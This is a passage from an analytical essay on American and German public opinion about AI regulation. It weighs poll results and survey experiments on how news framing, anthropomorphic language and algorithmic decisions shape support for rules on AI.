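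Quinnipiac also found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Most (86%) wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. People disagreed more about how much companies should limit development. When given four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

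The Rutgers survey asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Overall, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation, and Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) supported strict regulation at similar rates. The parties were 22 points apart in the Annenberg survey, which asked about what the government had already done. This may be partly because the Annenberg question also measures what people think of the government in power. Gottfried and colleagues found that since 2024 Republicans have become more confident that the government can regulate AI effectively, while Democrats have become much less confident. Among all adults, 67% had little or no confidence.

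Support for regulation also depends on what people think of current policy. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate. So someone who comes to want more rules may have changed her mind about the planned rules rather than about AI.

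The trend over time should also make us cautious about the differences between users and non-users. An earlier Quinnipiac University poll on AI, from March 2026, reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it got worse. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. If using AI simply made people like it, public opinion of it should have improved, although other things also changed, including the news about AI.

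### When almost everyone agrees

Support for some rules is now so high that it can hide the effect of knowledge. Quinnipiac found that 86% support safety standards. If a quarter of adults knew a lot about AI and all of them supported the standards, support among everyone else would still have to be about 81%. The gap in favor of the knowledgeable group can therefore be at most 19 points. For guardrails, which 91% thought important, it can be at most 12 points.

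A real gap would be smaller, since no group is unanimous. In a poll of 1,000 people, a difference of 5 or 6 points between a quarter of the sample and the rest could easily be chance. So if a pollster found no difference in support for guardrails between people who score well on a test and everyone else, we couldn't conclude that knowledge makes no difference.

When overall support is this high, a poll can't show much higher support among people who know more about AI. It could easily show much lower support among them, because their support could be far lower without pulling the average below 86%. It is therefore informative that daily users, who say they understand AI, still mostly support regulation.

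Groups have more room to differ on questions that divide people more evenly, such as whether AI companies should stop or slow down, or whether superhuman AI should ever exist. Measuring how strongly people feel can also help reveal differences. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% called guardrails "very important", which left some room for a group to differ from the rest. Asking people to rank AI regulation against other problems, such as the cost of housing, would probably show larger differences than asking whether they support it.

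People who support regulation won't necessarily do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people to see which were most likely to get them involved. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential and messages about existential risk had the least. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, however, most people called extinction, among other risks, a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. People can accept an argument about extinction without feeling that it has much to do with them. Fear for jobs also depends on believing that AI is capable, so people may act on that belief when they can picture the harm.

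### What experiments have changed

To test whether beliefs about AI's abilities change support for regulation, researchers would have to change the beliefs of randomly chosen people, confirm the change, and then ask those people whether they support regulation. No well-known experiment has done all of this, but several have done part of it.

A May 2024 survey experiment measured Americans' support for regulation but did not ask them what AI can do. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses and personalized teaching. Others read an equally long article on its risks, including errors, surveillance and students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The analysis covered 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 in the control group.

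Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group, people who had read about risks rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower, but rated the importance of federal regulation only 0.21 points higher. The article about benefits raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and didn't detectably reduce support for regulation. People may not see regulation and progress as alternatives, in which case good news about AI would give them no reason to want less regulation. Many people may also have already rated regulation near the top of the scale, which would limit how much the article about risks could raise their ratings.

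A flaw in the experiment makes these comparisons less reliable than they look. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so the two groups of readers were more careful, on average, than the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other avoids most of this problem, and the gap in expected effects between them was 1.2 points.

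The article about risks also mixed different reasons for concern. Errors suggest that AI is unreliable, while surveillance may be worrying because AI does it well. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the article had the effect, so readers can't use the result to choose between the two explanations for wanting rules. Other researchers have changed support for regulation by telling people about AI's environmental effects, which are unrelated to how powerful or reliable it is.

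Shorter messages have had smaller effects. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people read one sentence describing AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one. Some people also saw pictures of virtual assistants such as Siri, personal robots or menacing film AIs, but these did not change their opinions about what should happen to AI.

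*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. It tested the common complaint that describing AI in human terms leads people to overestimate it. Between January and May 2026, Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used human-like language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the rest described the same facts without it. Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI, including one on whether it would match or surpass doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

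The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one explanation predicts the data than another. When they combined both kinds of AI, the Bayes factors favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The experiment can't rule out small effects, or larger ones from reading such language every day for years. It also didn't test chatbots that talk about themselves in human terms, since people read about AI but didn't use it.

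A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they thought AI was worse for society than they had before (a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a change) and had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). But the evidence favored no change in their overall view of whether AI would replace human workers, which included the questions about doctors and teachers. The result was inconclusive on whether humans would lose control of AI, the belief such articles are most likely to affect.

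Hou and colleagues compared people's answers before and after they read the warnings, but had no comparison group. This matters most for the result on safety testing, because the second set of questions about testing was different from the first, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the later questions described harder problems, people would have sounded less confident even without reading the warnings. The result on society is more convincing because that question was the same both times. None of the questions was about regulation, and losing faith in safety tests could lead people either to demand better ones or to give up on testing and want a ban.

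Another experiment, which began in February 2023, tested whether dealing with an AI system changes people's views on policy. Researchers hired American workers on an online job platform and asked which of two tasks they preferred. The better task paid three times as much as the other. The researchers then told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had judged whether they were suited to it, but the decision was actually random. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers whether the government should use algorithms instead of people to decide matters such as parole, food stamps and police patrols.

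Having an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on these views, even among workers who had lost the better-paid task because of it. The workers were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a person's and put less effort into the work, so they had clearly noticed it.

The comments workers read during the task did change some of their views. Some workers rated eight expert comments about AI, either mostly positive or mostly negative, while others rated comments about fashion. Days later, those who had read mostly positive comments were 12 points more likely than the fashion group to support using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read mostly negative comments were 8 points less likely. Skeptics became more favorable after reading mostly positive comments, so people weren't just accepting the comments they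 already agreed with. Views on using algorithms for parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

The workers' explanations are rare evidence of the beliefs behind such changes. Among those who had read good news, 26% were most persuaded by comments about AI's accuracy and 21% by comments about safety at work. Among those who had read bad news, about a quarter cited racial discrimination and unfairness. These are mostly judgments about whether AI makes good decisions. Hardly any of the workers could have been thinking about superhuman AI, since only 15% were familiar with ChatGPT at the time.

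The experiment measured support for government use of algorithms, which is not the same as support for regulating AI companies. More than a third of the 2,375 invited workers dropped out before the final survey, although the main results held up under different assumptions about the missing answers. One decision about one task also gives people much less experience than a year of using a chatbot.

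Still, the workers' indifference to their own experience is surprising given the studies in which one algorithm's failure made people suspicious of others. One difference is that people in those studies were told the algorithm had made a mistake. A worker who misses out on a better-paid task learns that an algorithm turned her down, but not whether the decision was wrong.
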